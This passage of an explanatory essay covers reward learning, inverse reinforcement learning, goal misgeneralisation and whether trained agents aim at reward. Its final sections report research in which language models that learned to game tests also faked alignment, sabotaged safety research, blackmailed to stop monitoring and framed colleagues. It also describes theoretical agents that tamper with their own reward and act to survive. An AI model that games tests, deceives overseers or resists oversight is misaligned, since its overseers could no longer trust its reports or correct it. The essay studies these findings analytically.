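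Patel's later essay argues that learning from text and learning from reward work well together. A model that knew nothing would almost never write a working program, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from. Text gives it a starting point. AlphaGo began with human games and still played better than any human, although its successor AlphaZero did better without them. Patel also disagrees with Sutton that language models lack a model of the world. He thinks Sutton defines a world model by how a system acquired it, and that what the system can do is a more useful test.

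Patel accepts that the models' failure to keep learning while in use is a serious weakness. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes the reply that a system could keep learning even if the language model inside it didn't, for example by writing notes and reading them later. Sutton would probably ask what makes a note worth keeping, since without a goal the system would have no basis for selecting useful notes over useless ones.

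### Reward, objectives and feedback

Curiosity, bodily regulation, active inference and text prediction can all produce learning without an external reward, but each still gives the learner something to improve and feedback on how it is doing. A simpler kind of learning, in which a brain strengthens connections between neurons that are active together, may need neither.

| Kind of learning | External reward needed? | Number to improve | Feedback |
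|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | No | Intrinsic reward | How much predictions have improved |
| Bodily regulation | No | Drive | Real or estimated change in the body |
| Active inference | No | Free energy | Difference between expected and actual sensations |
| Text prediction | No | Prediction error | The token that came next |
| Linking neurons that are active together | No | None built in | None about whether the link is useful |

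Not all of these numbers are rewards. A text predictor's error, for example, comes from comparing its guess with the right answer. The claim that all learning improves *some* number may be true of the first four, but it is much weaker than the claim that all learning comes from reward.

In Godfrey-Smith's example of the last kind, an animal learns to prepare for food when it hears a bell, but nothing checks whether preparing helps. A mathematician may be able to find a quantity that such learning tends to increase, but the animal doesn't need to measure it.

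Learning without feedback can preserve links that no longer hold. If food stops following the bell, a rule that only strengthens links will leave the link between them in place, and the animal will keep preparing for food that doesn't come. Pavlov's dogs gradually stopped salivating when this happened, so even their learning must have involved more than this rule.

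## Inferring a reward from what an agent does

A programmer can look up a program's reward in its code, but a biologist has to infer what a squirrel finds rewarding from what it does. Computer scientists call this problem *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that earns the most under a given reward function, while the inverse problem starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the earliest methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They hoped to find out what natural systems maximise and to help machines learn skills by watching an expert. They also saw that many different reward functions can fit the same behaviour.

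### Many rewards for one behaviour

A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. If no action earns anything, all actions are equally good, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

Ng and Russell avoided such answers by choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Suppose a rat always chooses a lever that brings food over a chain that brings sugar water, and rewards must lie between 0 and 10. The method would assign 10 to food and 0 to sugar water, although the rat would have made the same choices if it valued sugar water at 9.

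A less obvious kind of ambiguity comes from a result that Ng, Harada and Russell had proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every situation s any number you like, Φ(s), with 0 for situations that end the run. Then add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to the next situation, s′. The best policies stay the same. In the corridor with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a side door worth 8, let Φ be 20 in the middle of the corridor and 0 everywhere else:

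| Step | Old reward | Added amount | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 18 | 18 |
| Middle to end | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20 | −10 |
| Start through the side door | 8 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 8 |

The corridor was worth 9 under the old reward, and under the new one it is worth 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9, so the agent still prefers it to the door. But the old reward suggests that the agent wants to reach the end, while the new one suggests that it loves the middle and hates the end. The agent won't linger in the middle, because staying there gives −2 a step (0.9 × 20 − 20), or a discounted total of −20 if it never leaves, while leaving gives −10.

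The method works because the added amounts cancel along any route, except for a term that depends on where the agent started, which it can't change. Ng, Harada and Russell wanted to use extra rewards to speed up learning without altering what the agent finally learned. They proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve what the agent finally learns is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

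Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that a learner with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one without them that starts with different value estimates. For many ways of choosing actions, an observer therefore couldn't tell a rat that enjoys the middle of the corridor from one that started out overestimating its value.

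An agent's mistakes are more informative about its reward than perfect behaviour is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses what various kinds of evidence leave undetermined even with unlimited data. A rat that never errs shows only that it prefers the lever. If it errs more often when two options are close in value, its error rate shows how close they are. Under one common model of such errors, a rat might choose the lever 88 per cent of the time when it is worth 4 more than the chain, but only 62 per cent of the time when it is worth 1 more. To infer the difference in value from these percentages, the observer has to know how error-prone the rat is in general. Even then, the ambiguity about the middle of the corridor remains.

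Ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is only to reproduce the best behaviour in the same environment, but it can cause problems in a different one. Suppose pressing a lever brings food half the time and sugar water the other half. A press is worth 5 on average whether the reward is 10 for food and 0 for sugar water or the reverse. If someone then changes the lever to bring only food, a press is worth 10 under the first reward function and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for rewards that depend on what follows an action, a learned reward may be almost unconstrained wherever the new environment differs from the old.

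An observer could adjust the lever and see what the rat does. If the rat always behaves optimally, watching it in enough different environments removes most of the ambiguity about its reward. The problem is harder if the observer doesn't know how rational the rat is.

### Separating what an agent wants from how it chooses

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a *planner*. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and blunders. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts. In the case of the rat that always presses the lever, at least three combinations work:

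| Planner | Reward for food | Reward for sugar water | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the best option | 10 | 6 | Lever |
| Chooses the worst option | −10 | −6 | Lever |
| Presses the lever whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Lever |

A rational agent with reward R behaves exactly like an agent that has the opposite reward and always chooses the worst available option by its own reward. A fixed rule that lists a response to every situation can produce the same behaviour with no reward at all. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy. Their one-line proof is to suppose a planner that ignores its reward and follows the given policy. They compare this result to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

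Seeing the rat in more environments can't distinguish the three agents, because they behave identically in all of them. Someone who wants to help the rat has no safe choice either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the rat's behaviour would make that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

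A good fit to a reward function therefore can't by itself show that behaviour is more than mechanical. If a biologist finds a reward function that predicts every movement a squirrel makes, a sufficiently long list of rules would predict the same movements. The list's success doesn't show that the squirrel is merely mechanical either, because a rational squirrel could make the same movements.

This doesn't undermine the devaluation tests, in which rats stopped pressing for food that had made them ill. A fixed rule could include the instruction "after illness from this food, don't press", but the experimenters had arranged the rats' training so that reinforcement couldn't have taught it to them. A reward function fitted to the same presses would leave out that history.

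For prediction alone, it makes no difference which combination of reward and planner an observer chooses. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes predicting what people do from finding out what they want so as to satisfy them. Only the second task requires separating reward from planner, since even perfect predictions of what people do don't show which actions are mistakes.

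### Whether simplicity can decide

Armstrong and Mindermann test whether an observer can choose the simplest explanation to rule out a ridiculous hypothesis, that an agent has its preferences upside down and always chooses the worst option. They measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is a million bits long. No combination of planner and reward that reproduces the same behaviour can be much shorter. Adding a short instruction to that program, perhaps a hundred bits, that sets the reward to zero gives the fixed rule. Another short addition gives an agent whose only reward is for doing what the program would do. Both descriptions are therefore close to the simplest possible. Turning a sensible description of the person into its opposite takes little more than two minus signs,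 one for the reward and one for the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, based on a less formal argument, that the description most people would consider reasonable is longer than these, because it has to specify which of a person's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description would have to include such details. People also disagree about what counts as rational. When psychologists presented the Allais problem, different people defended different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

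A serious objection to the conjecture is that the reasonable description may be long and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour, if people's brains really contain something like a set of aims and a method of pursuing them. The argument may also prove too much. One could describe the history of the universe by physical laws and a starting state, or by "laws" that list everything that has ever happened. If a short program generates that list, the two descriptions are about equally long, yet few physicists would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

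The objection is weaker against the agent with everything reversed. The reversed description is still a little longer, but such a small difference depends on the programming language, and another reasonable language could make the reversed description the shorter one. This applies even to a difference of ten bits, which would make the reversed description about a thousand times less likely if each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't make simplicity enough to identify the reward, since a rule that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the behaviour's own program.

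People still judge every day what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which aims are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simplicity and don't come from observation. This conclusion depends partly on the conjecture, but plausibly nobody who sees a man run for a bus and miss it considers whether he wanted to miss it.

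Looking inside an agent offers another kind of evidence about its goals. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, but Bob is betting so confidently that he may hold the one pair of cards that would beat her. She calls his bet. She may want his money, or she may be in love with him and want him to win. Now suppose Alice is a program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's confidence and calls if it is below a half. Both call here, but a reader can tell from the code which version is trying to win and which is trying to lose. To do so, the reader has to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents that, and brains have no such labels.

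### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, ask how an observer could decide whether to describe something as pursuing a goal. They start from Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings and explaining it by beliefs and desires. Physics is the better explanation of a falling stone, because saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it travels in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since the rule "heat if the room is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple.

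They turn this comparison into a calculation. A *device* follows a rule that links what it senses to what it does, and an *agent* does what would best achieve some goal, with occasional errors. The observer begins by considering each equally likely, works out how probable each would have made the observed moves, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent given moves) = P(moves given agent) / [P(moves given agent) + P(moves given device)]

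In their experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle is modelled as a device, its next move depends on what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 24 such combinations and four possible moves, which allows more than 10¹⁴ different rules. When the triangle is modelled as an agent, it heads for one of the four balloons.

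In one run the triangle goes straight to the magenta balloon. The probability of these moves is about 13 in a billion under the device description, averaged over all the rules, and about 12 in a million under the agent description. Both numbers are tiny because any exact sequence of moves is unlikely, but the second is about 940 times the first, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 99.9 per cent. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the device description is far more probable. A triangle can be inefficient and still count as an agent, as when it takes 66 steps to reach the blue balloon and 36 would do.

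The calculation reaches an answer that simplicity alone could not, because Orseau and colleagues limit what the triangle can be. It can have only four goals, and their agents have no motive for doing badly, which rules out a triangle that hates the magenta balloon and always picks the worst route. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer's assumptions. If the observer allows every rule that a computer could follow, some of those rules contain a complete planner, so describing an agent as a device lengthens the description by at most a fixed amount.

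Their test makes it somewhat informative to describe behaviour as maximising reward, since the circling triangle fails it. However, a system can pass and still be just as mechanical. Orseau and colleagues mention the part of AlphaGo that picks a move without searching ahead. It is entirely reactive, applying a fixed rule that maps positions to moves. A full description of that rule would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" describes the system in a few words, so it could count as an agent under their test.

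### Rewards learned from comparisons

Engineers who need a machine to do something useful can avoid part of this difficulty by asking people directly. Few people can write a reward function for a good summary or a graceful somersault, but most can say which of two attempts they prefer. A *reward model* is a program that learns to give each attempt a number that accounts for these judgements. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula, named after two statisticians:

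P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two attempts. If they are 2 and 1, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same percentage, because only the difference matters. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula's probabilities match the choices people made.

Paul Christiano and colleagues used this method in 2017 to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. They showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. One robot learned to do a backflip, though nobody had written a reward for it by hand. Developers later used the same approach to train chatbots.

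Mistakes are informative here too. If people never made them, their comparisons would show only how the attempts rank. Under the formula, people who prefer one attempt 73 per cent of the time reveal a reward gap of 1, and 88 per cent means a gap of 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of all possible pieces of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward of every step that can occur. They stress that this result depends heavily on people making exactly the kind of mistakes the formula assumes. Suppose tired judges answer at random 40 per cent of the time and choose correctly otherwise. They will pick the better attempt 80 per cent of the time, so the inferred gap will be about 1.4 whether that attempt is slightly or vastly better.

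So the formula also assumes a planner for the judges. It treats them as fairly rational, so applying it to a judge who always picked the attempt they liked less would give the reverse of their actual preferences. The learned reward also describes what the judges like, which doesn't show whether a machine trained on it comes to want the same things.

### The reward implied by a language model

Developers commonly train a language model to earn a high learned reward while penalising it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, the *reference model*. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, the best possible result of this training is

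π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp(reward/β) / Z

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the answer. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and is the same for every answer to that prompt. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

reward = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z

In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this identity to remove the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation, puts the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant β log Z cancels because both answers have the same prompt. The developer can then train the language model directly on people's comparisons.

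Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of one answer, from 0.2 to 0.4. Its implied reward is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, plus the constant. If training halves another answer's probability, from 0.2 to 0.1, its implied reward is about −0.07 plus the same constant. The two rewards differ by about 0.14, so the formula predicts that people would prefer the first answer about 53 per cent of the time.

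The subtitle of Rafailov and colleagues' paper, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is right in one sense. If training reached the best possible result, and we know β and the reference model, the identity recovers the reward that produced that result, up to a constant for each prompt. We can also use the implied rewards to rank new answers.

But the identity doesn't show that the model has a reward that explains its behaviour. It holds for any two language models, as long as the reference model gives some probability to every answer the other might give. One can calculate the "reward" a model maximises relative to its earlier version even if it was trained only to copy a novelist's style, with no comparisons and no reward. The calculated reward also depends on β, which isn't part of the model. If β is 1 instead of 0.1 and the model behaves exactly as before, the same two changes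 in probability imply a reward gap of about 1.4, and a prediction that people would prefer the first answer 80 per cent of the time.

### Preferences that language models state

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in language models by asking the models about their preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and combined the results.

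They then tried to explain each model's choices by giving every outcome a utility that varies randomly around an average. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = F((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance and F is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

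This is a demanding test, because a model might prefer x to y, y to z and z to x, and no ranking fits those choices. If a model chose between each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three options would form such a cycle. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent did. Larger models also had firmer preferences, and utilities fitted their choices better. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge in language models in a meaningful sense, and that models do more than repeat opinions.

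The low rate of cycles is good evidence that the choices are orderly, but weaker evidence about what produces the order. A purely mechanical table that ranked all 500 outcomes and always picked the higher one would produce no cycles. People's writing also contains fairly consistent views about which outcomes are better, so a model that had learned to predict people's answers would reproduce much of that consistency. A larger model would predict more accurately and so produce fewer cycles. We would therefore expect the improvement with size whether the model has preferences of its own or only predicts what people would answer.

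Some of the values Mazeika and colleagues report are harder to explain as an average of human opinion. In some cases models valued AIs above humans, or were hostile to the interests of particular people. These results count against simple copying, although a model asked what "you" would prefer might be predicting how a fictional AI would answer. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly. Its political bias fell, even in situations outside the training, which suggests that the model wasn't storing a separate answer to each question.

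The method of asking affects the result too. A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't say that two outcomes are incomparable, as a judge might say of a strict and a lenient sentence. The format therefore hides one way preferences can fail to fit a utility function. And a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent once the researchers combine its answers from both orders.

All these preferences are statements, and choosing "A" doesn't bring about the outcome it describes. To find out whether the utilities govern what a model does, researchers could give it tasks in which its actions affect the outcome, and see whether the ranking predicts which outcomes it works for. They could also look inside the model, as one might read Alice's code. Mazeika and colleagues say they have found internal representations of utility through which models rank outcomes. If altering such a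 representation changed what a model worked for, but not its knowledge of the consequences, that would be much better evidence of a value than a list of consistent answers.

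## Being trained by reward and aiming at reward

An observer who knows exactly which reward trained an agent may still not know what the agent now wants. Two famous cases, one about rats and one about people, seem to support opposite conclusions.

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on a weak current. When the electrode was in certain places, particularly the septal region deep in the forebrain, the rats pressed the lever again and again, though it brought them no food or water. They pressed much less once the experimenters switched off the current. The current doesn't seem to have disabled them, since *Speed and Oscillations* reports that stimulating the septal region doesn't interfere with a rat's movements or sense of direction.

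*Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* describes a more precise version, in which laser light activated dopamine neurons in mice that carried a light-sensitive protein. One lever delivered five seconds of stimulation, and another delivered none. The mice quickly learned to press the first lever, while mice without the protein did not. When the researchers swapped the levers, the three mice they tested switched too. The mice showed no sign of having had enough stimulation. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, a drink eventually stops being rewarding, but direct stimulation can keep strengthening a response while the body's needs stay the same.

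The other case is the experience machine, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. Once inside, they believe it is really happening. Nozick thought we would have reason to refuse, because we want to do certain things and not just experience doing them. Many people say they would refuse.

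What people say about an imaginary machine is weak evidence of what they would do, and some may just dislike change. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in such a machine and could leave it for their real lives. Most preferred to stay if their real lives were in prison, but otherwise about half did. Still, the other half would have given up a familiar and pleasant life for one whose main advantage was that it was real.

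The two cases are compatible, because the rats learned what the lever did by pressing it. The first press may have been an accident, and the current then made another press more likely, whether or not the rat had ever wanted such stimulation. So the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary hungry rat is seeking a brain state when it presses for food. People who refuse the machine haven't tried it, and they judge it by what they care about now. An afternoon in it might change their minds, as trying an addictive drug does for some people.

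### Turner's argument

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that machines trained by reward may be more like the people who refuse than like the rats. His main argument has two premises.

1. Reward affects a learner by changing its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds.
2. The changed parameters strengthen whatever led to the reward, and they need not represent reward itself.

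Therefore an agent trained by reward need not want reward.

For example, suppose a robot passes a can on the floor. It can pick up the can or walk on, and it gives each action a preference of 0, so it is equally likely to do either. It picks up the can, and its trainer presses a button that gives it a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 1, a simple learning method uses this rule:

change in preference for the chosen action = reward × (1 − its probability)

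The preference for picking up the can rises by 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, and the preference for walking on falls by the same amount. The robot will now pick up a can 73 per cent of the time. The reward determined the size of the change, but the robot doesn't have to record or predict the reward. If the trainer stops the learning and throws the button away, the robot will still pick up 73 per cent of the cans it passes.

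Turner then imagines that the robot becomes intelligent enough to discover what the button does, and asks why it would want to press the button. Its past rewards strengthened its responses to litter. They couldn't strengthen thoughts about the button, because it had none. If the robot cares about clearing litter, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually make it care about buttons instead. Turner suggests that people usually avoid *wireheading*, or stimulating their own reward systems directly, for the same reason. Someone who has learned to care about dogs doesn't want to become someone who would neglect them.

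Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours wanting to reach red things as much as wanting reward. His other example is evolution, which favoured genes that left many copies, though few people aim to leave as many copies of their genes as possible.

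This is a good argument that wanting reward doesn't follow automatically from being trained by it. It is weaker support for Turner's further prediction that reward will probably not be a trained agent's main aim, because "need not" leaves open how often it happens. Turner describes one way it could. If someone eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward may strengthen that thought along with the others. He also admits that most people, offered either pizza without pleasure or pleasure without pizza, would probably take the pleasure. By his own definition, an agent that reliably makes choices of that kind is a "reward optimizer", although he doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing. (Some philosophers think that wanting something consists in the brain's treating it as a reward, which would blur the contrast further.)

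The second premise also depends on the learning method. In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, as the robot's does. The agent in the corridor learned to estimate future reward, so it did represent reward.

People also differ from the robot because they keep learning while they act, whereas a machine whose training has ended only acts. *Two notions of a goal: target states vs. success metrics*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure by which it learns. Because people's learning continues, their wants can move closer to what rewards them, or further away, long after those wants first formed.

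### Agents that can reach their own reward

Some agents would interfere with their reward if they could. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent alter its observations before receiving them. They considered four ideal agents that calculate the consequences of every possible action, and asked which would use the box once they had learned about it.

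| What the agent seeks | What it could do with the box | Does it keep using the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Set its reward to the maximum for ever | Yes |
| A goal defined by what it observes | Show itself the observations that count as success | Yes |
| Correct predictions | Show itself something easy to predict | Yes |
| Knowledge of its environment | Show itself only what it has already chosen to see | No |

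The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the agent expects without using it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because if the box exists it gives a reward of 1 every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most Pr + (1 − P), even if everything goes perfectly in a world without a box. The first amount is larger when

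P > 1/(2 − r)

If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is more than about 67 per cent sure that the box exists. If r is 0.9, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure, because it has more to lose.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's program as well. An agent that can set its own reward to the maximum can lose reward only if something changes it into an agent that no longer does so. Under certain conditions, the best reward-seeking agent therefore behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results rather than formally proving them, and no computer could run their agents.

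Turner accepts that an ideal agent of this type would wirehead, because it is designed to consult expected reward before every action, but he denies that training produces such agents. Ring and Orseau assume that reward governs the agent's choices and work out what follows, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

An agent can understand where its reward comes from without pursuing it. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Bill Hibbard proposes that an agent should judge outcomes by its model of the world instead of by what it observes. Suppose an agent wants a room to be clean and knows that the delusion box can show it a clean room. Its model predicts that the real room will stay dirty, so it has no reason to use the box. Someone who refuses the experience machine because they want real friends reasons in the same way. Such an agent needs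 an accurate model, but Hibbard points out that an agent without one has simpler problems. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

### An agent that ran past the coin

These arguments leave open what real training produces. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran an early test with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and pits to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives a reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and became good at reaching the coin.

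The researchers then put the coin in random places and let the agent play without further training. It still avoided obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what it was rewarded for.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes touch the coin by accident, so its score needs a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved:

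| Player | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Trained agent | 59.13% |
| Trained agent after their own correction method | 71.70% |

The trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than a player that just kept moving right, and its skill at avoiding obstacles could explain the difference. In one level it repeatedly jumped against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues had a reason to stress the ordinary agent's failure, because they were promoting their company's method, which in this version used one piece of human feedback to choose between two possible goals. However, the first experiment had found the same failure. Langosco and colleagues did find that their agent missed the coin less often than a player that couldn't see it, so their agent may not have ignored the coin completely.

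One part of the agent's network chose actions, and another part estimated future reward to help train the first. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The researchers then replaced the solid wall at the end with one the agent could pass through. If the agent had been seeking the place where its network predicted the most reward, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it ran through the wall and kept going all 114 times it got there. Training with reward had produced the running, but neither the coin nor the network's estimate of future reward controlled it during the test.

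In training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same actions and the same reward, so the agent had no experience that could separate them and could settle on any of several goals. An observer who infers a reward from behaviour faces the same ambiguity. Goal misgeneralisation became much rarer when just 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level.

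Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues separates a goal from the means to it. An agent in a maze collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the on-screen pictures of the keys it was carrying. The keys may have become rewarding in much the same way as the sound of Skinner's food dispenser.

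It is less clear that the CoinRun agent had a goal in any demanding sense. It did well on James's test in one respect, since it got past many different obstacles on its way to the right. But a player that chose at random among three moves collected nearly as many coins, and "move right and dodge" may describe the agent about as well as "it wants to reach the end". Langosco and colleagues applied the test for separating agents from devices, which their co-author Laurent Orseau had helped devise, to paths they had constructed in a simple grid. The test gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed. This supports their definition of goal misgeneralisation, but it doesn't show what the CoinRun agent was doing.

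### Language models that exploit their scoring

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. A language model asked to write a program may get the full reward by making the program stop before the tests run, or by writing the expected answers into it. The cheating alone doesn't show whether the model is now trying to get a high score or is repeating a trick that past rewards strengthened.

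In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share their developers' aims and sabotage research on AI safety. The tasks came from Anthropic's own production training. The models had not been rewarded for any of these other behaviours during training. When the training instructions described the cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat but mostly did not develop the other behaviours.

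Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found the same pattern with a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. The versions that learned to cheat did so almost every time by the end of training. They also became more willing to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking the rules. Models trained with an instruction that called cheating acceptable behaved about as well on the blackmail and framing tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so they may not work for every model.

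The models with and without the instruction learned the same tricks for the same rewards, but behaved very differently afterwards. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on what the rewarded action means in its context. Similarly, a child who gets sweets for sneaking past a parent in a game may learn something different from one who gets them by stealing, even if both make the same movements.

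Jose and Stastny tried to supply the harmless meaning before the reward training, by training a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then expressed approval of cheating and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than a model that hadn't seen the documents. Its average misalignment score, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. A model's stated opinion of an action may therefore not reliably predict how being rewarded for it will change the model. Giving a model a fixed good character also doesn't seem to prevent it from learning to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first trained models to reject gaming tests, but the models still learned to game them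 when rewarded for it.

These results show that reward changed far more than the behaviour that earned it. They don't show that the models wanted to cause harm, because a model trained on many stories about cheats may act like a character in one. Jose and Stastny found some support for this kind of explanation. When they trained a model on documents that linked cheating with particular ethical views, and then rewarded it for cheating, it expressed those views.

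### Testing whether a model is after the score

Researchers can test whether a model is trying to please whatever scores it by changing what it believes about the scoring and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different stages of its reward training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the *grader* (the program that scores the model) rewarded completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then received a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

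| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reward training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reward training | 87% | 9% |

This resembles a devaluation test. A model with only a fixed habit of finishing tasks would break the promise equally often in both conditions. The late version usually gave up the task when it had learned that honesty would be rewarded, which suggests that expected approval from the grader governed its behavior. It may instead have been defying OpenAI's leadership, since the documents always gave the leadership the opposite preference to the grader's. But in tests of programming style, the researchers also paired other authorities without the grader. During reward training, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its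 choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat. Changing what these versions believed about the grader's preferences shifted their behaviour towards those preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Learning to cheat may therefore teach a model to care about scoring in general, as well as teaching it particular tricks. In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) judged that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how an evaluation scored them.

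The o3 results count against a general claim that systems trained by reward don't aim at it. Language models may be unusually likely to aim at reward because they learn about rewards and graders from text before reward training begins. Turner's robot had no thoughts about its button for training to strengthen, but a language model may already have such thoughts, and Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case. His view could still survive in a narrower form. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or seeks it for some other purpose, such as avoiding changes to itself. A student who works only for marks may love getting high marks or may want to become a doctor, and changing what earns marks would affect both in much the same way.

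### Having an aim of one's own

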